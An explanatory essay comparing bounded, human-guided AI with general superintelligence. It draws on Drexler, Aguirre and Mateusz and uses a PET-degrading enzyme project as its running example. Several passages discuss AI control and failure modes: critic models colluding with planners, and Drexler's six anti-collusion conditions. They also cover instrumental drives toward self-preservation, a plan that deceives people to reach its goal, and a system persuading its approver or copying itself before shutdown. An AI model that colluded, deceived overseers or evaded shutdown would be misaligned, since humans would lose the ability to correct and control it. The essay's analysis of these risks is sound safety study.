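# Human-Guided Bounded AI and General Superintelligence as Routes to Transformative AI

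## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about what kind of system would bring it about. On one route, people set the goals, and bounded AI systems, which have limited scope, ability or freedom to act, work out the detailed designs. On the other, developers build general systems that plan and act across all domains, and keep improving them until they far exceed human ability. Many of the largest AI companies say they aim to build general systems. Some researchers argue that bounded systems could deliver most of the benefits with much less risk.

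Following one task down both routes shows how they differ. A chemist wants an enzyme that breaks down PET, the plastic in most drinks bottles. She writes a specification, meaning a statement of what the design must and must not do, which she can use to check it. The specification covers which plastic the enzyme must break down, at what temperature and at what cost, and which by-products she will not accept. A model proposes candidate proteins, her laboratory makes and tests some of them, and she picks one.

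Chemists already work in roughly this way. Enzymes that break down PET release acid, which hampers the process, and neutralising it adds significantly to the cost. Norton-Baker, Komp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Guided Identification of PET Hydrolases from Natural Diversity*, therefore looked for enzymes that tolerate acid and heat. They built a statistical profile of 61 known PET-degrading enzymes, used it to pull 10,633 similar sequences from public databases, and ranked these with a model trained on 513 published test results. In later rounds they added predictors of heat and acid tolerance, and finally models trained on their own measurements. They tried to produce 475 candidates in all and obtained fewer than half, 221, in usable quantity. They still needed laboratory tests to find out which of these worked, and 115 broke down PET, including 91 not previously known to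 do so.

People decided that acid mattered, and the same kind of search produces a different result when they change the specification. *Deep Learning‐Driven Discovery and Engineering of an Efficient PETase* describes a search of 246 million proteins for an enzyme that works at body temperature. The search found one that shares less than half its sequence with the known PET-degrading enzymes.

Now suppose someone tells a general agent to halve the plastic in a river, without asking for an enzyme. The agent may design one anyway, or it may work out that an enzyme would do little in cold moving water and instead order floating barriers or pay a bottling plant upstream to change its packaging. It places the orders, hires the contractors, measures the result and revises the plan. The main attraction of such an agent is that it can find solutions the chemist would never have thought to list. But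 nobody has written exclusions like hers for it, because nobody knew in advance what to exclude.

### Transformative AI, general systems, agents and superintelligence

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its effects and left its inner workings open. His more detailed definition covers any one of three things: AI that can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution; AI that can do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, at about the cost of employing people; or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives a transition on that scale.

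A general system is an AI system that can do most kinds of cognitive work, including work that nobody specifically built it for. The more familiar term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but writers disagree widely about how capable a system must be to qualify. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses AGI to mean roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses full AGI to mean matching or beating top human experts at essentially everything, which no single human can do.

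An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. Human oversight of agents is better treated as a matter of degree, although the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, includes working with little or no oversight in its definition. A system that plans a whole experiment and then waits for a signature before each purchase still chooses its own steps, but it has a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve steps before they take effect.

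A superintelligence is a general system far more capable than people, or than large human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work. A system that outperforms everyone in only one domain does not qualify. Under Genewein and colleagues' very demanding definition, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

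Transformative AI need not be superintelligent. Karnofsky argues that the impact could come from a few domains in which AI does better than people, for instance if it could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments to test them. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) offers nuclear weapons as a precedent, since they have few uses but permanently changed war and international relations. However, the paper calls them transformative only in a narrower sense, and holds that even electricity, on its own, was less transformative than the industrial revolution. A single narrow AI system would therefore probably have to work on science or engineering, where results spread into everything else, to meet the stricter standard set by the industrial revolution.

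Many narrow systems together could also meet the definition of transformative AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, sets the threshold at replacing people in at least half of economically useful work, and explicitly counts a collection of specialised systems that reaches this threshold. So the definition does not favour either route.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

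In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes three properties that the phrase "advanced AI" conflates. Autonomy is how independently a system acts. Generality is how broad its scope is and how well it can adapt to new tasks. Intelligence, in his usage, is how competent it is at the tasks in question, so a very narrow system can be highly intelligent.

He also gives a rough test for each. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to"; self-driving cars pass, and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, does not. It is strong in generality if it handles tasks that nobody trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 passes that one and a self-driving car fails. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best, or, for a general model, across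 a broad range of tasks. Applied to four kinds of system, the tests come out about like this:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins | Weak: it returns a structure and stops | Weak: it works on molecules and nothing else | Strong |
| A chatbot that only answers | Weak as a product | Strong | Weak for GPT-4, strong for the best models of 2026 |
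| A coding agent | Strong, within its permissions | Strong where a general model drives it | Strong in programming |
| A superintelligence | Strong, on Aguirre's account | Strong | Beyond any group of human experts |

Two of these rows need qualification. The chatbot is weak in autonomy only in the form its developer sells. The same model becomes an agent if it is given a goal, some tools and a loop that feeds its answers back to it, and the phrase "can easily be made to" covers this possibility. Whether a system counts as autonomous may therefore depend on whether one is rating the product or the model inside it.

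The coding agent is harder to classify, because it falls in the same category as a superintelligence if each property is judged pass-or-fail. Aguirre treats his categories as points on continuous scales, and the two systems differ by degree in how long they can work alone, how far their skills extend beyond software, and how they compare with a whole research field rather than just a good engineer. Anyone who uses the three properties to draw a line has to set a threshold for each.

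Aguirre sees the danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and he wants governments to keep developers from building them. That would leave tool AI, which stays under human control because its autonomy, generality or ability is limited. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, describes systems with only one of the three properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, as the least troubling. Systems with two are more useful and riskier. He claims only that tools are not inherently unsafe, which does not mean they are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

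### Four senses of "bounded"

People who recommend bounded systems mean at least four things by the word, and the chemist's project can show all of them.

She can bound the task by having the model propose 200 sequences that should work on PET at 60 °C and then stop. This sense of "bounded" is the closest to the one in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which describes AI services that each deliver a bounded result for a task. Drexler holds that bounding what a system works on does not require bounding what it knows.

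Or she can use a system with bounded ability, one that could not do much outside its domain even if somebody asked it to. A model trained only on protein sequences, for example, cannot write a persuasive email. *Bounded AI might be viable*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, bases its position on this sense of "bounded". It defines bounded AI as AI that can have large effects, but whose effects stay within a chosen domain and obey constraints there. Its existing example is AlphaFold, and its hypothetical one is a laboratory assistant that understands the drug literature and designs experiments but has no skill at persuasion and could not copy itself to another computer. A system can be weak at dangerous tasks and still be good at the useful one. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, gives the example of a pocket calculator,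 which is close to perfect at the arithmetic it supports and useless for proving a theorem.

Bounded permission restricts what a system may access without reducing its ability. The chemist's model might be capable of ordering synthetic DNA but have no account to order it with. Today's coding agents mostly have bounds of this kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues them: Anthropic's Claude Code has a list of blocked commands, OpenAI's Codex starts with network access off, and Devin, another coding agent, can reach only the code repositories that its users open to it. Mateusz also adds a bound on permission to his laboratory assistant by requiring a person or a simple automated check to approve every experiment before it runs.

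The last bound is on time, and it usually comes with a cap on money and computing. The search stops at a set deadline or when it has spent its budget. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described AI systems as doing roughly what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

"Bounded" also has a looser meaning, which can cause confusion. The economist Herbert Simon argued that real decision-makers never have the information or computing power to find the best possible plan, and settle for an adequate one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies his idea to AI agents, which pursue goals under limits of information, resources, authority and time. In Simon's sense every agent is bounded, including a superintelligence. Advocates of the bounded route want more specific limits, ones that people have chosen and can keep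 in place.

A system can be bounded in some of these four senses and not in others. A superhuman general model given one night to work on one protein has a bounded task and bounded time, but almost no limit on its ability. A protein model that runs for years has limited ability, but no tight limit on its task or time. The kinds of limit also rest on different assumptions. A limit on permission depends on the controls that enforce it, and the system may be able to get around them. A limit on ability doesn't need those controls, but somebody has to show that the ability is really missing. A time limit does little if people keep restarting the job.

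Much of the disagreement among supporters of the bounded route is about which of these to rely on. Drexler relies mainly on bounded tasks, time and resources. Mateusz limits ability first and then adds limits on permission, while Aguirre restricts combinations of ability and autonomy. Hyland and colleagues would limit each agent's capabilities, permissions and resource budget, and get breadth by combining many agents. An objection that defeats one of these proposals may not apply to another.

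### Two questions, and the cases in between

Which route yields more capability and which is easier to make safe are separate questions, and an argument about one often has no bearing on the other. If specialised tools turned out to design molecules as well as any general agent, the bounded route would look stronger on capability, but a poisoner could still use the tools. Likewise, chemists with tools might not be able to cure the same diseases as general agents, even if those agents turned out to be uncontrollable. Aguirre expects that cures would take longer without AGI and considers the delay a real drawback, but he still prefers tools.

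The comparison on capability is also between whole arrangements. The bounded side includes the chemist, her model and her laboratory, as well as the days she takes to read the results. Comparing the model alone with the agent would be unfair to the bounded route because it would leave out what the chemist and laboratory contribute. Ignoring the days she takes to read the results would unfairly make the bounded route look faster than it is.

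Many real systems do not belong wholly to either route. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) describes a general language model that operates Rosetta, an established program for designing proteins from physical principles. A user sets the objectives, and the model runs the program, examines the results and refines the design. It matched specialised models and expert baselines with the standard amino acids, and did comparably well with non-standard building blocks, where the specialised machine-learning methods fail. Prompting alone was often not enough to make the model issue valid Rosetta commands, so the researchers had to build a structured environment around it. The language model's generality, the narrow tool and the careful interface all mattered. In the terms above, Agent Rosetta has a bounded task and a bounded set of actions, but the model at its centre has broad ability.

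Combining limited components raises the same difficulty. Aguirre hopes to assemble such components into something broadly capable, as do Hyland and colleagues. But Hyland and colleagues recognize that if one fully general component with access to everything coordinates the others, that coordinator is itself an unbounded system, so they would bound it too.

These mixed cases matter more than they did two years ago. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that general systems mostly behaved as assistants and did not act on their own, largely because they were not good enough at it. That has changed. Genewein and colleagues list achievements that include translating a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and a run that autonomously found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. In their December 2026 survey, *Autonomous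 scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues describe systems that link reading, hypothesis, experiment and analysis into one loop. They expect people to remain central to framing problems and to critical judgment, though that is a forecast about how laboratories will choose to work. Enzyme design is moving the same way, and *EnzymeRSI* (2026) presents a recursively self-improving system for it.

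The bounded route was once mainly a proposal about what to build. By December 2026 it is also a choice about systems that people already use. The chemist may well have a general agent, and she can give it a single task, a deadline and no purchasing account. But she cannot easily reduce its capabilities, because that would require a developer willing to train a different model.

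## People set the goals and AI services do the bounded work

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued for versions of the bounded route since the 1980s. In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), he separated technical AI, which would deal with the physical world, from social AI, which would deal with human minds. An automated engineer could speed up machine design without being able to pass for a person in conversation. This distinction is based on what a system understands, so the automated engineer might only design machines or might also build them.

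Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up that question in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that warned about superintelligent agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, whose main example is Google Maps. Karnofsky considers it a tool because, although it plans routes far better than he can, it isn't trying to maximise anything. In his terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it and lets the user decide whether to take it.

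If Karnofsky is right, a tool can find plans as good as an agent's, because the two differ only after the planning is done. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both disputed that tools would be as safe as this suggests.) However, a tool doesn't carry out its plans. That hardly matters for a drive to a restaurant, but a chemical plant takes thousands of steps, and somebody has to carry out each one. In much of his later work, Drexler looks for ways to have AI do those steps too, without handing the whole project to one agent.

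### General ability from a collection of services

Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the way people make AI systems. In his summary of the report, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) says that researchers consider a problem, define a space of possible solutions, write down an objective, and run an optimisation procedure to find a system that does well on it. The resulting system is a service. The predictor of acid tolerance in the PET project is a small example.

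Those steps are also tasks, mostly narrow technical ones, so AI can take them over one at a time. In his EA Global talk, Drexler gave two examples from before 2019. AI systems were already designing neural networks that outperformed human-designed ones, and DeepMind had beaten human judgment at choosing hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training. Once AI can do enough of the steps, developing services becomes a service itself. People can then ask it for a service that doesn't exist yet, and it will train a new model or combine existing ones.

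This makes the collection of services general, even though no single service is. Drexler calls the arrangement Comprehensive AI Services, and says "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI. If he is right, bounding every task does not limit the range of tasks the collection can do, because that range comes from all the services together and can be expanded on request.

A bounded service can still have deep knowledge. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology to translate a book well, but it would only take in text and produce text, and its job would then end. Drexler also separates learning from competence. People use "intelligent" for both, calling a child intelligent for what she can learn and a senior expert intelligent for what he can already do. Developers can separate the two by training a model and then freezing it,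 so that a service performs at a superhuman level without learning on the job. Shah thought that this overlooked the systems people worried about most, which keep learning or planning while they work, for instance by using an external memory. His objection is stronger now that coding agents keep notes and plan over many steps.

Drexler argues in his report that a single general agent would add nothing compelling to these bounded services. He doubts that "learn everything" describes one task. A reward for skill at organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling a tennis-playing robot would be a bundle of rewards, and each could train its own service. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of the report compares this to the difference between evolution and engineering. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately,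 and each beats the body at its job. The analogy is good for machines but perhaps poor for thinking, because translating a chemistry book and planning a chemical synthesis draw on much of the same knowledge, while a car and a crane share few parts.

### Faster AI research without a self-improving agent

Drexler describes how AI services could improve AI technology recursively. No service would need to modify itself or have the goal of becoming smarter, unlike in the usual story of an intelligence explosion, where an agent repeatedly rewrites its own code and gets better at it each time. In Drexler's account, one service might propose network designs, another might choose training settings, and a third might test the results. Improvements go into a common stock of algorithms, tools and models, which developers use to build the next round of services, including better research services.

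If a researcher had to approve every experiment, the core loop of basic research would run at human speed, and a competitor who dropped that requirement would pull ahead. Drexler's report therefore distinguishes participating in the work from guiding and monitoring it. People can stop participating in the loop and still decide what the research should aim for and watch what it produces. Drexler considers this acceptable because basic research produces techniques and does not act on the world. Applications that do act on the world raise other concerns, and he sees human oversight of them as part of what makes a service valuable.

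Shah reads the services model as predicting rapid progress, with an intelligence explosion before anyone builds a general agent. This would support the claim that services can match general agents in capability, but it would leave people less time to adapt. Drexler also acknowledges in his report that the same services would help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

His line between research and application is also less clear than his argument requires. A system that runs experiments on a company's computing cluster can gain access to hardware, data and the training of later models before anyone deploys a product. The argument does show that a system that makes improvements can be separate from what it improves, but the developer decides whether to keep them separate.

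### The agency architecture

The 2019 report mostly treats services as a supply to draw on. Drexler has since said more about how to organise them for a large project. In 2023 he proposed "open agencies", and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), an essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he developed them into what he calls an agency architecture, using "agency" to mean an organisation, as in a space agency. Institutions already divide up work that is too big for one person. Some staff draw up plans, leaders choose among them, other units carry out the parts, and auditors check the work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which he wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude as a synthesis of the series, Drexler observes that a space agency can get spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody in it understands everything.

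Suppose the chemist runs her PET project this way. She gives her specification to several generative models, which compete to propose plans and criticise each other's. One plan is to search natural sequences, as Norton-Baker and colleagues did. Another is to design a protein from scratch, and a third is to keep an existing enzyme and find a cheaper way to neutralise the acid. She will discard most of the plans, but this does little harm because a plan has no effect until somebody adopts it.

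She then chooses, with advice from other models that look for problems and lay out the trade-offs. She may learn from one that the protein designed from scratch might not fold, and from another that searching among natural proteins will use up most of her budget on laboratory tests. These models could learn to give advice that is persuasive rather than right. In his 2019 report, Drexler proposes optimising advice for how well things turn out if the client follows it, with no credit for getting her to follow it. He adds that competition may still favour perversely appealing advice.

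Specialised systems carry out the plan by doing separate jobs, each with a budget and a schedule. One orders DNA for 200 candidates, one runs the laboratory robots, and one analyses the measurements. Developers reward them for reliable results at low cost, so taking extra resources would lower their reward.

Meanwhile, monitoring systems track spending, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to the chemist. If the first batch yielded too few proteins in usable quantities, a monitor could report it, and she could ask the planners for a revised plan before paying for the second.

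The same arrangement can handle the broader request to halve the plastic in a river, because the planning models aren't limited to enzymes. The person in charge sees the options they propose before anyone acts on them, and can reject one for a reason she hadn't thought to write down. The agency still gets the unexpected ideas a general agent would offer, without letting an AI act on them unsupervised. This works only if somebody can lay out the best plan in advance, in a form that a person can compare with the alternatives.

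Drexler reserves the agency for work like building a factory or developing a drug, and thinks a single agent suits narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game. He also stresses that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles in an agency, so he believes the arrangement still works at superintelligent levels.

### Why Drexler expects an agency to be safer

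Many safety researchers accept the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources, preserve themselves and avoid interference. Drexler agrees that this is true of systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but he denies that high ability brings such goals with it. Animals strive to survive because natural selection favored those that did. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that developers, by contrast, select models for how well they perform tasks, and that a model's own survival isn't part of the training objective.

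*Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, another of his essays, adds that selection also works differently, since evolution removes failed organisms while training adjusts a model continuously. Useful designs also spread between unrelated AI systems through publications and shared code, whereas bats had to evolve wings separately from birds. Drexler thinks all this produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence to a task when somebody prompts it or gives it a role.

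This removes one reason to expect a drive for survival, but others remain. A system switched off halfway cannot finish its task, so training on long tasks could reward staying on. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes a lot about self-preservation. In 2023 Drexler noted that models had simulated characters who threatened their perceived enemies and talked of conquering the world. He treats such behaviour as a problem for engineering and governance. That seems fair, but his conclusion then depends on how well the engineering goes.

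In a discussion with Shah, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem. A service that plans a cure for cancer has a bounded job because it stops once it has written the plan, but the plan might include deceiving anyone who could get in the way, if that makes the cure more likely. Dai granted that a person could read the plan and reject it, but he was imagining a builder who had removed that review to save time. Shah agreed that the dangerous subgoals could return "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner. He expected them to be easier to find and fix there, though he admitted he couldn't really say why.

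An agency depends heavily on the models that criticise plans, and they are no help if they collude with the planners. Drexler's answer to this worry dates from around 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, urged him to publish it. Drexler looked for conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy even for entirely selfish systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six, which would apply to the chemist's project roughly as follows.

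| Condition | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | In the enzyme project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many | Ten critics review each plan |
| Effect of a defector | The others can carry on without it | One defector spoils the scheme | Any critic can expose a bad plan |
| Similarity | They share a history and objectives | They differ, and their roles conflict | Critics score by finding the planners' mistakes |
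| Communication | Any pair can talk freely | Information flows through a few channels | Critics receive the plan and nothing else |
| Repetition | They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone | No critic remembers earlier reviews |
| Shared knowledge | All of them know the circumstances | They do not | No planner knows who will review its work |

Drexler argues that builders would want the harder conditions for ordinary reasons, because competing proposals improve the answers, varied critics catch more errors, and frozen models give stable results. The system can then be trustworthy even though nobody trusts any single part of it.

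Yudkowsky has made the standard objection to Drexler directly. If twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, they will probably find a way to cooperate, perhaps one the designer never considered. They might not even need to exchange messages, because each could model how the others reason and cooperate if it predicts that they will too. People could not take part in this arrangement because they cannot model the systems equally well. Drexler answered that the objection assumes minds, while he proposes systems that perform tasks, and that ruling out a promising approach requires something like a theorem.

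Neither of them has a proof. Drexler's conditions seem to protect against models that predict each other poorly, but that protection should weaken as the models get better at it. A more ordinary weakness is that the cheapest way to fill all the roles is with copies of one model under different prompts. Copies share a history and are well placed to predict each other, so a company that uses them fails Drexler's condition on similarity, even if it assigns each copy a different role.

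His remaining argument is about corrigibility, which means accepting correction. A goal-driven agent may defend its goal against change. In an agency, goals come as prompts, and any sensible plan allows for revision, so the chemist is following the plan when she cancels the second batch of DNA. This argument is persuasive for the project as a whole, but it applies less well to a single system in the middle of its own long job, where the cancellation is an interruption that its instructions didn't mention.

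### What integration might add

The early critics mostly accepted that services would come first and would be safer, but they doubted that services could keep up. Shah based his doubt on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had overtaken systems built from hand-designed parts. He expected a single agent to beat a collection of services at most tasks as soon as anybody could make one.

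Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, gave reasons why an integrated system might outperform separate services. Many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He accepted that a system could have modules, but argued that structures a system learns for itself tend to work better than ones whose roles and connections people have to specify, or at least understand. People also reuse the same mental faculties for nearly everything. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to merge them, especially if the merged system can pick up new tasks without retraining, which would make it effectively a general system.

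Ngo concluded that the services model faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. An overseer that assigns work to all the other services is also a concern. It would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning ability, and enough time to carry out complex plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

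Drexler's agency gives that job to people, with models to advise them. Ngo expected people to be replaced for the sake of efficiency. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice adds only expense, and the system that replaces her might well be given an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

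Alexander asked whether anyone can separate thinking from acting. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people manage them with common sense learned in thousands of other domains. Drexler accepts that a service for such work would need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as it goes, but he doesn't think this makes it an agent. Alexander was less sure. Thinking well involves choosing what to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to attack first, and systems that make these choices for themselves might come to outperform those that don't. If so, Karnofsky's sharp distinction between calculating and executing becomes less clear, because a planner that runs its own experiments acts many times before it displays a recommendation.

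*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had left readers picturing a separate model, trained from scratch, for every task in the economy. That year, Drexler conceded that a single technology, the language model, could translate, write code and answer medical questions, whereas he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He also thought general agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them.

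But he argued that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can fit one broad model to a focused role with some extra training or a prompt. This is a good answer to Ngo's point about shared faculties, because every service now has all of them. However, a service built on a general model is bounded by its instructions and permissions, and no longer by what it can do. It is also more likely to share its training with the models meant to check it.

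Ngo's point about tasks that cannot be divided is harder to answer this way. Drexler replies that large projects have a structure of their own, whoever carries them out. He thinks merging planning, decisions, management and auditing into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks, and that any gain in simplicity would be illusory. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he adds that systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestrating them has become central. That evidence is ambiguous, because when one general model makes the plan, calls the tools and checks its own output, an engineer would count many components but Ngo would see something close to a unified agent. A fairer test would give the same models the same project twice, once in separate roles with a person choosing among plans, and once as a single agent that keeps track of the whole problem.

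## Limiting what AI systems are able to do

Drexler relies on how people divide up the work, so he would put models of any ability into an agency. Other supporters of the bounded route want developers to avoid building some abilities, or some combinations of them. They accept that this may delay cures and inventions but argue that the delay is worth it.

### Aguirre's limit and the guarantees he asks for

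Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He objects to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence because this combination makes people so effective, and so would let companies replace them outright. He thinks nobody could control a system with goals and abilities beyond their own, since they could neither understand nor predict it. Companies and countries are racing to build such systems partly to gain power, but he expects them to lose power to the systems instead.

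The limit Aguirre proposes in Keep The Future Human would still allow superhuman systems in narrow fields, capable general systems that answer questions without acting, and general systems at human level. The chemist could keep her protein model and consult a chatbot that knows more chemistry than she does, but she could not hand her work on the river to an agent that outperforms her at everything. Aguirre thinks she would lose surprisingly little, because physics and medicine already have human experts, who could do more with better tools.

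If a system has any freedom to act, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, meaning a probability that something will go wrong and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such numbers, for example the average time between failures of a component. Suppose the chemist lets a system order DNA without her signature. The guarantee might be that fewer than one order in 100,000 will include a sequence from outside an approved list. The reason to believe it might be that a short, separate program checks every order, and that engineers have proved the program blocks any order containing an unapproved sequence. Nobody could give a comparable figure for the river agent, because nobody has listed the things it might do wrong.

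*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses policing to explain why such numbers are easier to get for narrow systems. Developers of a face-matching system have to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure the errors, so they learn the error rate while building it and can break that rate down by ethnicity or age. A police force that asks a general model to summarise witness statements skips these steps, and there is no agreed standard for a correct summary to test it against. This supports Aguirre on ordinary mistakes and bias. It is weaker support for what worries him most, because an error rate measured on past cases is weak evidence of how a system might behave once it has the chance to do damage.

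Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether people can manage powerful AI tools. He is reassuring only about tools roughly as capable as the best systems of March 2025, and developers have since gone well past that level. His limit on combinations would still apply to the newer systems, but his optimism about managing the systems it permits may not.

### A zone between useful and dangerous

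Mateusz's proposal at Convergence Analysis considers which abilities to leave out of AI systems. It is a fallback in case governments fail to slow AI down and researchers don't learn in time how to make very powerful systems safe. Following the researcher Adam Shimi, Mateusz describes the danger as effects on the world that have no known upper limit and that nobody can interrupt. If people can't make systems with such effects safe, they could instead build systems that have limited effects and that they can stop.

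He treats each ability as a separate scale. Some combinations of scores are high enough for a system to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence, and some are high enough for it to cause a catastrophe nobody can stop. Between those two thresholds there may be a "Goldilocks zone", where a system is useful enough but not yet dangerous. Systems in this zone would have very uneven abilities.

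Because developers will sometimes be unsure whether a system is safely inside the zone, Mateusz wants them to state how large its effects could be and how reliably people could interrupt those effects, both inside and outside its domain. Developers who are less certain about the size of the effects need to be more certain that they can stop them. He wants the tightest limits outside the domain, because people usually have less control over what happens there.

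Mateusz's laboratory assistant searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells or on organoids, which are small lab-grown models of organs. It has to understand the literature, design experiments, browse the internet, turn what it reads into a space of chemicals to search, and correct faults while the experiments run. To keep it from persuading people or copying itself, he would not let it have a good understanding of human psychology, social dynamics, or the relevant computer engineering. His safety measures fit into the four boxes roughly as follows.

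| | Limits on the effects | Ways to interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside drug research | The search favours drugs similar to ones already tested, so surprises should be smaller | A person or a simple automated system approves each experiment, and long animal and human trials come before any wider use |
| Outside drug research | The assistant cannot persuade people or copy itself to other computers | Its operators can shut it down, since it has no copies elsewhere |

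Limits on the assistant's abilities protect the other measures. Without them, it might persuade the approver to allow an experiment, or copy itself before it is shut down. Mateusz argues more generally that controls added after training work only if the model is too weak, in the relevant respects, to get around them. Limiting abilities is the main advantage of his proposal over one that relies on permissions alone.

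The weakness is that the required and forbidden abilities overlap. An assistant that reads widely about drugs for depression will learn some psychology, and one that corrects faults in automated experiments probably needs to understand some software. The overlap is much worse in another of Mateusz's examples, a software engineering agent that must be good at writing and testing programs but unable to introduce security holes deliberately. A programmer who can recognise and repair a security hole generally knows how to make one. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the useful abilities are this hard to separate from the harmful ones, and he counts medical research and life-critical software as high-risk domains.

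So the zone might be wide for protein structures and close to empty for programming. Mateusz lists its size among his open questions and adds, "Does it exist at all?" His evidence that an AI can be strong in one ability and weak in another is OpenAI's model o1, which in early 2025 could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after someone explained how. He wasn't sure how long such gaps would last. They were accidental, and developers had good reason to close them, so they are poor evidence that developers can deliberately keep one ability weak while a system's other abilities improve. AlphaFold is better evidence, because its narrowness comes from what its developers trained it to do.

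Evidence from humans is mixed on whether a generally capable mind can lack a specific ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that abilities share a common core. But someone with dyslexia or dyscalculia can be very able in general and still struggle with reading or arithmetic. Mateusz wonders whether an AI system could be designed with a similar gap.

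He rules out using bounded systems to automate research on making AI safe, though many people would want to. Developers have to understand a domain well enough to recognise bad effects early before they can bound a system in it, and he thinks nobody understands alignment research that well. Bounded systems could still help with pieces of it that people can check. If he is right, the bounded route could speed up medicine a great deal but do much less for the research that would let people build stronger systems safely.

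Conjecture, an AI company, has proposed cognitive emulation, an approach related to Bounded AI. Developers would restrict how a system reasons and would try to make it good at chess, for example, "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". People have long experience of predicting human reasoning and its mistakes, so they might be able to tell where such a system's abilities end. But the restriction could rule out some of the most useful narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, which work in ways that no human expert does.

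### Aguirre's argument from waiting

Any limit on what AI systems can do may leave some benefits out of reach. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre defends accepting slower progress on cures by arguing that waiting too long is much easier to correct than rushing. People who wait can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still benefit, but if they rush and lose control, they may not get another chance. He would have humanity as a whole decide later whether to build it.

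This makes tool AI more a temporary stage than a final goal, and other supporters seem to agree. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies future technologies, interviewed experts for a scenario built around tool AI. Nearly all of them preferred that future, at least for the near term, and the organisers thought most saw it as a way to keep the option of AGI open. The interviewees were not a random sample, since they included Aguirre.

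But whether Aguirre's phrase "almost everyone" is accurate depends on how long people wait. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, which is around 62 million a year. That is less than one per cent of the world's population, so the phrase is fair for a wait of a year or two, but most of today's adults would die during a wait of fifty years.

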